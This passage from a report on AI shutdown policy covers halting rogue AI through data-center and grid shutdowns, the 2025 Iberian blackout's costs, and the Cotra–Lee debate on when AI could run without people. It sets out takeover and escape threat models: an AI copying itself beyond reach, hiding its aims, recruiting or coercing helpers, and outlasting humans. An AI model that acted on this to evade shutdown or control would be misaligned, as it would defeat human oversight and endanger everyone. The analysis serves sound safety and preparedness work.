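Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both prefer preparing in advance to improvising during a crisis. Vermeer recommends that countries agree on their responses beforehand so that each can act quickly on its own territory. Gruetzemacher wants governments to protect supplies of food, medicine and power, because officials who expect people to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one. The higher chance of a shutdown might also deter a hostile AI system from attacking.

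According to Ya Libnan, AI companies are also rehearsing their responses to a catastrophic AI incident, but mostly by planning how to educate members of Congress.

The most detailed list of preparations is in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are only in data centers. If a system has spread widely to personal computers, they do not know whether anyone could shut it down, and even finding all the copies might be effectively impossible. They mention cutting off parts of the electrical grid only as a possible approach for further research.

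Most of their proposals would therefore have to start before an emergency. They list 35 measures and judge that 15 face no technical obstacles, 12 need significant technical work, and 8 do not yet have a working prototype. The table shows the measures that would most help people carry out a shutdown.

| Measure | Technical readiness | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High | Officials would know where the chips are |
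| Inspect data centers | High | Inspectors could confirm that the chips are still there |
| Limit the release of dangerous open-weight models | High | Fewer copies would run outside known sites |
| Move AI chips into registered data centers | Medium | Officials would have fewer sites to shut down |
| Protect weights from theft | Medium | Thieves would find it harder to run copies elsewhere |
| Build chips that can verify their own location | Low | Officials could find chips that owners had moved |
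| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low | Officials might find copies on personal machines |

"High" readiness means only that the technology exists. Governments would still have to agree to use it, and a country that suspected its rivals of hiding chips might refuse to declare its own. Barnett and colleagues think international tracking should begin soon because many plans depend on it and delay will make it harder. They also cite a 2025 forecast that the world's computing power for AI would increase tenfold in two years.

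RAND's researchers admit that their proposals would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that governments that wait would need far more intrusive measures, which might not work. This is a reasonable argument for tracking large data centers, since only a few companies can build them. It is harder to accept for home computers, where a system that could find a rogue AI could also spy on the owner. Tracking large sites would limit how many copies of an AI system could work together, but it would not find a downloaded model running on a home computer.

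## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal: what a power cut costs the people who need the power

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their grid electricity within about 90 seconds. Officials who wanted to apply Gruetzemacher's test could learn a lot from that blackout about the harm a power cut does.

This blackout was accidental, and it did less harm than it could have because the weather was mild, neighbouring countries helped, and the power was back by the next morning. A deliberate cut that had to last until people had dealt with a dangerous machine would probably do much more harm.

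### How the grid collapsed

*28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout in Spain and Portugal the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ten months and found many interacting causes.

The grid failed because its voltage rose too high, even though it had enough generation. Operators keep voltage down partly by having power stations and special coils absorb reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage around it rises, which may cause protective devices to disconnect other generators too.

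According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, power on the grid swung back and forth twice in the half hour before the collapse. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Spain had coils that could have lowered it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides summarising the investigation, shows that about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had less than two minutes to switch on the rest, which they had to do by hand.

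| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
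| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation. The three large disconnections at the start totaled 2,010 MW, less than 8% of Spanish demand. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest, as intended, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation.

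A grid under strain can therefore turn a small disturbance into a national blackout. Voltage also rises when power lines are lightly loaded, which is another reason to plan carefully before disconnecting several large data centers at once.

### How engineers restarted it

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few stations that can do a "black start" using their own batteries or diesel generators. Hydroelectric stations are good at this because the water turns the turbines once someone opens the gates.

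The first station supplies a nearby line and a few customers, then provides the electricity to start a second station. Together they form an island, a small working grid whose generation has to match its demand at every moment. If engineers connect too many customers at once, or rooftop solar panels start producing unexpectedly, the island can collapse and they have to start over. When several islands are stable, engineers synchronize and join them.

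Importing power from a neighbouring country is easier. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that France reconnected a line to Catalonia at 13:30, less than an hour after the collapse. France was sending 700 MW within minutes and later up to 2,000 MW, while Morocco supplied 900 MW. The four Spanish nuclear reactors that had been running could not help with the restart, so gas-fired stations raised their output from about 5,000 MW before the blackout to 12,000 MW.

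Spain had restored about 51% of demand by 23:00 and almost all of it by 07:00. Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16.

Spain needed its neighbours' help to restart its grid. Power Magazine lists six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, where engineers tried and failed to restart the grid from local power stations and had to wait for power from the next zone. Telephone systems at generating companies and local distributors also broke down, which made the work harder to coordinate.

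If several governments blacked out their countries together to stop an AI system, none of them could draw power from a working neighbour. Their engineers would have to restart each grid from its own power stations, the method that failed in six parts of Spain. They might also have no internet, and they would have to check the grid's computers for copies of the AI before relying on them.

### What the blackout cost

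Trains, traffic signals and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula. Electric trains and traffic lights without batteries stop working at once. Mobile phone masts often have batteries, so many keep working for a few hours, then fail when people most want news.

The authorities attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from the fires or fumes that can occur when people improvise light, heat or power at home. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that officials had missed. They used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout, then compared the prediction with the actual number.

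In Spain, 167 more people died than predicted on the day of the blackout and the next two days, an increase of 2.4%. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300 deaths. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of these deaths, perhaps because the blackout disrupted home nursing and care homes. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal.

Over the full week, the Spanish increase was no longer clear either, possibly because the blackout brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days. The interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so chance could explain the result. The blackout had also stopped civil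 registries from reporting deaths to the system for a few days.

The blackout probably killed more than eight people, but nobody knows whether it killed a few dozen or a few hundred. Other blackouts seem to have been deadlier. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths, and a blackout after a 2019 typhoon in Tokyo to an 11% rise in all deaths over three days.

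We estimate the economic loss from the electricity that people did not receive. If supply rose steadily from zero to 51% of demand by 23:00, and then to 100% by 07:00, Spain went without about 250 gigawatt-hours, the same as losing all power for ten hours. We assume that each missing kilowatt-hour cost €10. This is far above the price of electricity because losing power can idle a worker or spoil a freezer of food. The Spanish loss is then about €2.5 billion, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

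### Why three weeks would cost more than fifty times as much

A three-week blackout would last about 50 times as long as a ten-hour one, but it would probably do more than 50 times the damage. Many services have a buffer, such as a battery, a tank of diesel, a water tower or a week's supply of medicine, so a short blackout does little harm, but they fail once the buffer runs out.

A simple model with five equally valuable services shows the effect. When the power goes out, the first service fails immediately, and the others fail after half a day, two days, five days and ten days. Each costs €6 billion for every day it is down, a figure chosen so that ten hours without power costs €2.5 billion.

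| Time without power | Services down at the end | Cost if it grew in proportion | Cost in the model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 hours | 1 | €2.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| 1 day | 2 | €6 billion | €9 billion |
| 1 week | 4 | €42 billion | €123 billion |
| 3 weeks | 5 | €126 billion | €525 billion |

The delays are invented, and real services are not equally valuable. The model also leaves out how one failure causes another. A hospital generator needs diesel, the tanker driver needs a filling station with a working pump, and the hospital and the driver may need a telephone to arrange the delivery. But people adapt, and engineers would use whatever electricity they had to keep the most important services going. In Northern Ireland in 1974, sewage pumping was in danger within two weeks even though the power stations never stopped completely.

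### The argument that dependence disarms the switch

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early version of the argument that people cannot switch off machines they need. Its narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries earlier, after a scholar warned that machines would one day supplant people. The scholar argued that if people suddenly lost every machine, along with their tools, clothes and knowledge of mechanics, humanity would go extinct within six weeks.

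That is far worse than a power cut, which leaves people with their clothes, hand tools and engineers. Butler's scholar wanted people to destroy the more advanced machines while they still could, rather than give up. After long arguments about a mangle that washerwomen used, the Erewhonians agreed to get rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years, and they survived with the older machines.

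*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and others (2025), describes how people could lose control of AI without an attack or sudden takeover. Companies, governments and cultural institutions have had to serve people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and support. If AI systems do more of that work, institutions need people less. Competition makes it hard to avoid replacing people with AI, because a company or country that keeps people in those jobs may lose to one that uses AI.

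The same automation that weakens strikers also makes everyone who uses the service need the machines more.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis of October 2026, applies the argument to switching off AI systems. An organisation may have full legal authority to stop a system, and staff standing beside the hardware, yet come under growing pressure to keep it running because it has no workable alternative. The analysis suggests asking whether people could take a job back from a machine in practice, since the legal right to do so may not be enough.

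*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a hospital that adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. People would see a later proposal to remove the AI as killing 100 patients a week, even though it would only return the hospital to a standard that everyone recently accepted. With each improvement to the best system, people would therefore lose more by unplugging it.

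The example persuasively explains why people would hesitate to switch the system off, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to do so. That depends on how dangerous the system is.

### When a cut is worth its cost

The following rule is this report's own. Cutting the power is worthwhile if:

e × p × L > C

Here p is the chance of a disaster if nobody cuts the power, e is the chance that the cut would prevent it, L is the loss the disaster would cause, and C is the loss the cut would cause. Gruetzemacher's test compares L with C. The rule also includes p and e because the disaster might never have happened and the cut might fail.

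Suppose that the disaster would cost €1 trillion and that cutting the power has a 50% chance of preventing it. The cut is then worth €500 billion multiplied by p, the probability that the disaster would happen without it. If the cut costs €2.5 billion, the estimated Spanish loss from the blackout, it is justified when p is above 0.5%. A longer cut would cost more, so it would need much better evidence of danger.

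| Time without power | Chance of disaster needed, if costs grow in proportion | Chance of disaster needed, using the model's costs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 hours | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 week | 8.4% | 24.6% |
| 3 weeks | 25.2% | Not worthwhile even at 100% |

The ten-hour cut would probably not work, so it is a worse choice than its low cost suggests. The data center described earlier has 48 hours of diesel, so it would have kept running through the whole Iberian blackout, which lasted 16 hours at most. Against machines with that much backup power, e might be 1% instead of 50%, and the ten-hour cut would be worthwhile only if p were above 25%. Cuts long enough to outlast the generators are more likely to succeed, but they could cost hundreds of billions of euros.

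The answer also depends heavily on L. If the disaster would cost €100 trillion, even the three-week cut is worthwhile once p passes about 1%. People who think AI could kill everyone would set L higher still, so they would consider almost any blackout with a real chance of working justified. They would then disagree with more sceptical people mostly about p and e. The calculation should also count deaths, both from the cut and from the disaster.

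Cutting power to a smaller area changes the result much more than any revision of L would. If shutting down one data center costs €10 million and has the same 50% chance of preventing a €1 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile at any p above 0.002%. However, it is hard to act while the machine is still in one data center.

Waiting for better evidence can make a power cut less likely to work. Suppose officials are considering a three-week blackout that would cost €126 billion. On Monday they think the chance of disaster is 10% and the cut has a 50% chance of working, so the cut is worth €50 billion and they wait. A week later the danger is obvious and the chance of disaster has risen to 60%, but the AI system has copied itself widely and the cut has only a 20% chance of working. The cut is now worth €120 billion, which is still less than it costs, so officials who follow the rule would again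 leave the power on.

### Why a small group may still fail

The rule treats society as one person who suffers the harm and receives the benefit. When a small group cuts the power, most of the harm falls on other people, such as an 85-year-old woman in Spain whose nurse cannot reach her. Those people did not agree to the power cut and may not believe the warning.

Their objection can be rational. Suppose the group thinks the chance of disaster is 5% and the public thinks it is 0.1%. With the original figures, the group values the cut at €25 billion and the public values it at €0.5 billion. Since the cut costs €2.5 billion, the same rule leads the group to support it and the public to oppose it. If the cut prevents the disaster, the public sees a blackout but no proof that it was needed.

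When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered turning off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the plan became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. MIRI uses this example to argue that a shutdown against AI would be far harder to agree on, because people would first have to believe in the threat. It calls a quick, large-scale response to a rogue AI "realistically impossible".

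That claim is too strong. Edison's tribute had no practical benefit, so even a small risk was a good reason to drop it. In 2020 many governments closed schools and businesses for weeks to slow a pandemic, at enormous cost and despite loud opposition. But people could see the hospitals filling up, and there might be no such visible evidence while an AI system was still preparing to do harm.

The group would also have to keep the power off. On 28 April, grid operators began restoring supply immediately, and a line from France was live within an hour. They would do the same after sabotage, and most of the public would want them to. If the saboteurs did no lasting damage, the power might be back in less than a day. Officials could order the operators to wait, but they would face growing pressure to restore power as the buffers ran out and more people died.

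### Keeping dependence reversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that this outcome is not inevitable, because independent fallbacks, people who retain the necessary skills, and tested changeover procedures can reduce the cost of stopping a system (C in the rule). If preparation halved the cost of a three-week cut from €126 billion to €63 billion, the chance of disaster needed to justify the cut would fall from about 25% to about 13%.

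Portugal had a fallback of this kind in 2025. Tapada do Outeiro, a 990 MW gas-fired power station, does not sell electricity on the market and exists only as a reserve, according to Linnert and colleagues. On 28 April its staff started it without power from the grid and used it to restore power to northern Portugal. A reserve like this looks wasteful in most years, and a company competing on price would have little reason to keep one unless paid to.

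The failed restarts in Spain show that fallbacks need regular testing. The investigators recommend that operators run realistic black-start tests every three years, and that grid companies and generators rehearse a restoration together at least that often. They also want grid operators and important power stations to be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without public networks. If they don't test and rehearse, operators may discover only during an emergency that a generator will not start or that the telephone is dead.

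A hospital could prepare for losing its AI in much the same way. It could run one ward without the system for a day every few months, keep paper records that staff know how to use, and train new doctors to diagnose patients unaided. The fallback would also have to be independent, because a second AI system that ran on the same model or in the same data center might have to stop along with the first.

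These rehearsals would cost money and might harm some patients, while a rival that skipped them would look more efficient. MIRI describes two investment firms with equally good AI systems, one that checks every recommendation and one that follows them unchecked. If the AI is reliably better than people, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every hospital or firm to maintain a fallback, much as grid rules can require power stations to prove they can restart.

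Even with a well-rehearsed fallback, using the switch would do harm. If MIRI's hospital can save 100 patients a week without its AI and 200 with it, 100 more patients would die in each week of a shutdown. The staff would at least know that number in advance, and that the hospital could stay open.

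## When AI could run without people: the dispute between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee

Fallbacks reduce people's dependence on machines, but machines could also come to need people less. If they stopped needing people at all, people could no longer stop AI by refusing to supply it. A saboteur could still cut a power line, but robots would repair it.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could run without people. Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He thinks it is as likely to take more than 50 years as less, and sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

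### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In a January 2026 blog post, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". That would take robots and a chip industry as well as clever software. If people still ran all the power stations, an AI system that could give correct instructions for running one would not be self-sufficient until it had robots there to do the work.

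The most urgent job would be keeping the electricity on. Robots would have to move fuel, replace burnt-out transformers, clear fallen trees from power lines and restart stations after a fault. In the data centers, they would have to replace pumps, fans and failed chips.

Making new chips would take much more. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto them with lithography machines. The most advanced of these machines each have about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Each supplier needs its own materials, tools and electricity, and trucks and ships have to carry everything between them.

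The robots would wear out as well. A robot that repairs trucks needs another robot to repair it, a factory to make its motors, and mines to supply the metals for their wiring and magnets. Over decades, the machines would also have to find new ores as old mines ran out, cope with their own pollution, and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage power lines.

### Why killing everyone too early would end the machines

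Cotra chose this milestone partly because it bears on human extinction. If AI systems killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would lose their electricity and repairs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees with that rough figure.

Michael Vermeer reached a similar conclusion by studying how AI might kill everyone. He led a three-person RAND team that expected to find no way for AI to conclusively threaten human extinction. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the team's study of nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A combination of diseases, or a few hundred million tons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, could plausibly kill everyone, but either would be immensely hard to carry out.

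The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing, such as chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last is necessary because the first attack would probably leave survivors. Vermeer calculates that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. The AI system would have to find those people after most of its maintenance workers, including electricians, had died. Even if the survivors were willing to work for it, they would be far fewer than the tens of millions of people it needs today.

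The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to RAND's study, AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But an AI system that failed to kill everyone might still kill billions.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Cotra expects software to be automated first. A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measures automation by what would happen to an industry if all its people left. Farming would stop, because tractors and harvesters don't run themselves. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when it would produce more if the people left.

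Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip-making, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mainly be building enough robots and installing the software in enough places.

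Lee has written about robots for years and has learned to distrust schedules of this kind. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have the robots. He suspects repairs, human labor and thin profits held them back, because he knows of no technology they lacked. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but the company will still need years to replace most taxi drivers.

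Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from this last stage. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable ones, so he would not expect self-sufficient AI for at least a decade even if a company unveiled the prototype tomorrow. Cotra thinks companies will automate factories while the software improves, so that much of the work is done before the software is ready.

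AI might also be able to run without people or humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves from common materials. Cotra thinks nobody can safely assume this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades.

### Robot hands, durability and repair

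Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but most aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software is poor, which was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies are also a long way behind. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which human hands judge using many touch sensors.

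Recent evidence on robot hands favors Cotra. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best ones now match or surpass a human hand's dexterity. But the robots in car factories slow down or stop when they encounter a different part or an unexpected situation, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, and Renault still calls human dexterity irreplaceable.

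Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot may need to go back to the factory when one motor in its elbow wears out. The published trials are short:

| Trial | What the robots did | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, South Carolina, 2025 | One model moved 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months | It did the same task throughout, in an area prepared for it |
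| ZhaoFeng, a Chinese bearing maker | About a dozen robots reached around 1,000 hours of running time in a year | They took 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, and a skilled worker takes about 15 |
| Figure 03 endurance test, October 2026 | One robot walked for nine days on a treadmill | It drew its power through a cable and handled nothing |

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes the BMW trial, and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes the one at the bearing factory. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) describes the treadmill test. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so neither factory trial shows that a humanoid can last one normal working year.

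The number of robots is growing much faster than their working hours. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to laboratories or to companies collecting training data. The research firm IDC put shipments at nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. A Chinese industry report put the number at more than 40,000 for China alone, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The counts probably differ because people disagree about which robots are humanoid and which sales to include.

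Cotra asked Lee whether people should extrapolate if robots as good as human bodies existed and production doubled every year. Suppose factories make 50,000 such robots in 2026, production then doubles annually, and AI systems need 30 million robots to replace the people who sustain them. If the robots last for many years, the number in use passes 30 million in 2035, close to Cotra's ten years. If each lasts only a year, the number passes 30 million in 2036, because each year's new robots are only about half of all those made so far.

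But if each robot lasts only a week, factories would have to make about 1.6 billion a year to keep 30 million working, and they would not reach that rate until 2041. Car makers produce fewer than 100 million cars a year. Lee is therefore right that poor durability could break the trend, but robots that lasted one year would keep Cotra's forecast roughly on schedule, and that is much easier to achieve than a human working life.

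### The last 1 percent of each job

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in most jobs, with people doing the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid robot, and it only needs a person to put a box of parts beside it. Companies can greatly increase production this way without replacing every worker.

The robots at the bearing factory succeed more than 98% of the time. Each load takes 40 seconds, so a robot attempts 90 an hour. If it failed at 2% of them, someone would have to deal with almost two failures every hour. One worker could look after many robots, which would save the company a lot of money, but if that worker never came back, each robot might stop within the hour.

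Plans for early "unmanned" factories also included some people. A Japanese government study in the 1970s planned one in which a crew of 10 would replace about 750 workers, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981). The robot maker Fanuc announced a factory where robots would build other robots, with 100 supervisors at first and 200 after expansion. Ten people out of 750 is 1.3%, close to Lee's figure for the work left after automation.

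If machines took over 99% of the work done by the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, the last 1% could still employ 35 million people. Many of them would have to work in particular places, such as a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or the crawl space under a house.

Cotra accepts that specialised machines cannot cover all these tasks, but she expects general-purpose robots to do so, just as one chatbot learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at about the same time. Figure, an American robot maker, tested its robots on tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a version trained without a large set of data on human behaviour. The improvement supports Cotra's view that better training carries over to new places. However, a robot that fails at almost half its chores would still need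 plenty of human help. The results also come from Figure itself, which sells the robots.

### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Tacit knowledge is what skilled people know how to do but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, know details such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

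AI systems might learn these things before the people vanished. TSMC cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects for AI chips, so companies have a strong financial reason to train AI in the skills of TSMC's workers. If some knowledge was still missing, very capable AI systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee is not sure that companies have enough financial reason to replace the people who still work in chip factories. He suspects that the routine work is mostly automated already, so replacing the remaining people would save their wages without making the factory much faster. He concedes that building more factories would be very profitable, and that a shortage of experts may be the main obstacle. This concession helps Cotra's case, because companies would then have a reason to capture the knowledge that Lee thinks AI would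 lack.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have much less reason to train AI on the many obscure products that chip factories depend on. A firm with 30 employees that makes one kind of valve may never attract an AI company's attention, but the chip factory would still stop without that valve.

### What each would accept as evidence

Cotra and Lee would both watch progress in robotics. Cotra wants to track how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots factories make, and she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee wants to see data on robots' cost, repairs and numbers. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong.

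By that test, events in 2026 went against Lee's forecast. In the debate, Cotra spoke of about 10,000 humanoids a year, and IDC counted more than twice that many in six months. Unitree, a Chinese maker, cut the average price of its humanoids by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But if buyers mostly want robots for research and display, sales could stall before the robots become useful. GXO, a large warehouse company, plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).

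Cotra and Lee disagree about what it would mean if specialised machines spread quickly while humanoids remained rare. Cotra would count it as progress, because machines would be doing more of the work that keeps AI running, but Lee would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a factory in Shanghai already uses robots to plug memory cards into servers, an example the two would probably interpret differently.

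Cotra would most like someone to map every step of AI production, count the people at each one and track the total over time. A falling total would be better evidence than robot sales that people were becoming unnecessary, rather than just working beside more machines.

### NASA's lunar factory and the problem of closure

Engineers studied a similar question in 1980, when NASA considered a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. An industrial system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. A system with 100% closure could keep running without deliveries.

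The ten-week study cost less than $1 million, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Its leaders had wanted to avoid the controversial subject of self-replication, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on it in the third week. Four members then formed a team to work on it. They designed a factory that would start from 100 tons of equipment. Robots would mine lunar soil, and other machines would extract metals from it, cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The factory would make another 100 tons of its own components in a year.

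The chapter on their work, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), reports that earlier studies of ordinary space manufacturing had found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable. The engineers called the remaining parts, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics, "vitamin parts" because the factory would need them in small amounts and could not make them itself.

Bringing in microchips by rocket was a sensible compromise for a lunar factory, since they are light, but an AI that depended on people for the chips it runs on would not be self-sufficient.

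When deliveries stop, a system with 96% closure can copy itself only until its stock of imported parts runs out. If each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons of imported parts, and the first factory has 40 tons in its warehouse, there are enough parts for ten copies. One factory becomes two, then four, then eight, and the parts run out after three more. Each of the 11 factories could still make 96 of the 100 tons needed for another copy, but none could complete one.

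Closure gets harder to raise as it approaches 100%. To get 90% of its materials from lunar soil, the factory would need to process between 2 and 14 tons of soil for each ton of product. Getting all of them would take 45 tons of soil per ton of product for the team's own design, which used 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 tons for a design that used 84, the number American industry used. Designers could therefore make closure much easier by using fewer, more common materials, provided the machines still worked.

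Adding a machine to make a missing part can create new gaps, because the new machine has parts of its own. The total number of kinds of part needed depends on how many new kinds each one adds on average. If 1,000 kinds add an average of 0.5 new kinds each, and those do the same, the total reaches 2,000. At 0.9 it reaches 10,000, at 0.99 it reaches 100,000, and at 1 it grows without limit. The NASA team argued that the total must be finite, because people on Earth already make every machine with other machines. But the team could not say how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and NASA's next leaders did not fund the work.

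On Earth, AI systems would start with existing mines and factories, so they would not have to fit everything into 100 tons. The world economy already has 100% closure, but it relies on people, and all of them would have to be replaced. The NASA study suggests that the last few percent could take as much effort as all the rest. That supports Lee, although the study's engineers had no AI that could design around a shortage.

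### Which supply would fail first

AI systems might keep running for years without any new chips. If 5% of the still-working chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, about 60% will still work after ten years (0.95^10). The 5% is an assumption, and chips that run hot all day might fail faster.

| Years without new chips | Chips left if 5% fail each year | Chips left if 20% fail each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
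| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% |

Electricity would fail much sooner. No country has tried leaving its grid without staff, so how long one would last is a matter of judgement. Coal stations would use up the coal in their bunkers in about a day if nobody moved more in from the yard. Nuclear reactors would shut down automatically after a fault and stay off until someone restarted them. Gas and hydroelectric stations could run for longer, but somebody has to correct small faults before they spread, and the Spanish grid collapsed in about 90 seconds even with staff on duty. A large grid would probably fail within hours or days. Diesel at the data centers might keep them running for two more days.

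After a week without people, most data centers would have no power, but if 5% of chips fail each year, 99.9% would still work. A lack of power would therefore stop most data centers before chip failures did. A few sites with solar panels and large batteries might keep running for months or years, until a cooling pump or an inverter failed and no robot could replace it.

This changes what an AI system would need before it could safely do without people. Cotra's definition requires the whole chip industry, but a system that could run power stations, cooling and its own robots would have ten or twenty years to learn chip-making from what people had left behind. If Lee is right that restarting the factories might take decades, a system that lost 5% of its chips a year could still have about a third of them after 20 years, and could make them last longer by keeping spares switched off. A system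 that lost 20% a year would have almost none left by then.

An AI system might therefore be able to survive people's deaths some years before it met Cotra's definition. Until then, its robots would probably be its weakest point, because they have to keep the power on and they wear out faster than the chips.

### From tens of millions of people to a few thousand

Cotra thinks the number of people that AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. While AI needs tens of millions of people, it has to keep a large part of the world's economy working. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it could rely on coerced people or willing helpers.

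The table assumes a world population of 8 billion and shows how common helpers would have to be.

| People the AI needs | Share of humanity that would have to help |
|---:|---:|
| 30 million | 1 in 270 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |

An AI system would struggle to recruit one person in 270 for a project that threatened everyone else. It could probably recruit one in 800,000, who might work for money, under threat or out of sincere belief, and it would not have to tell them what they were working on.

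These helpers might not need special skills. Cotra imagines people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras who do whatever the AI tells them. Lee agrees that AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. But he doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because the tasks are too varied and too far apart. He thinks it would take closer to tens of millions.

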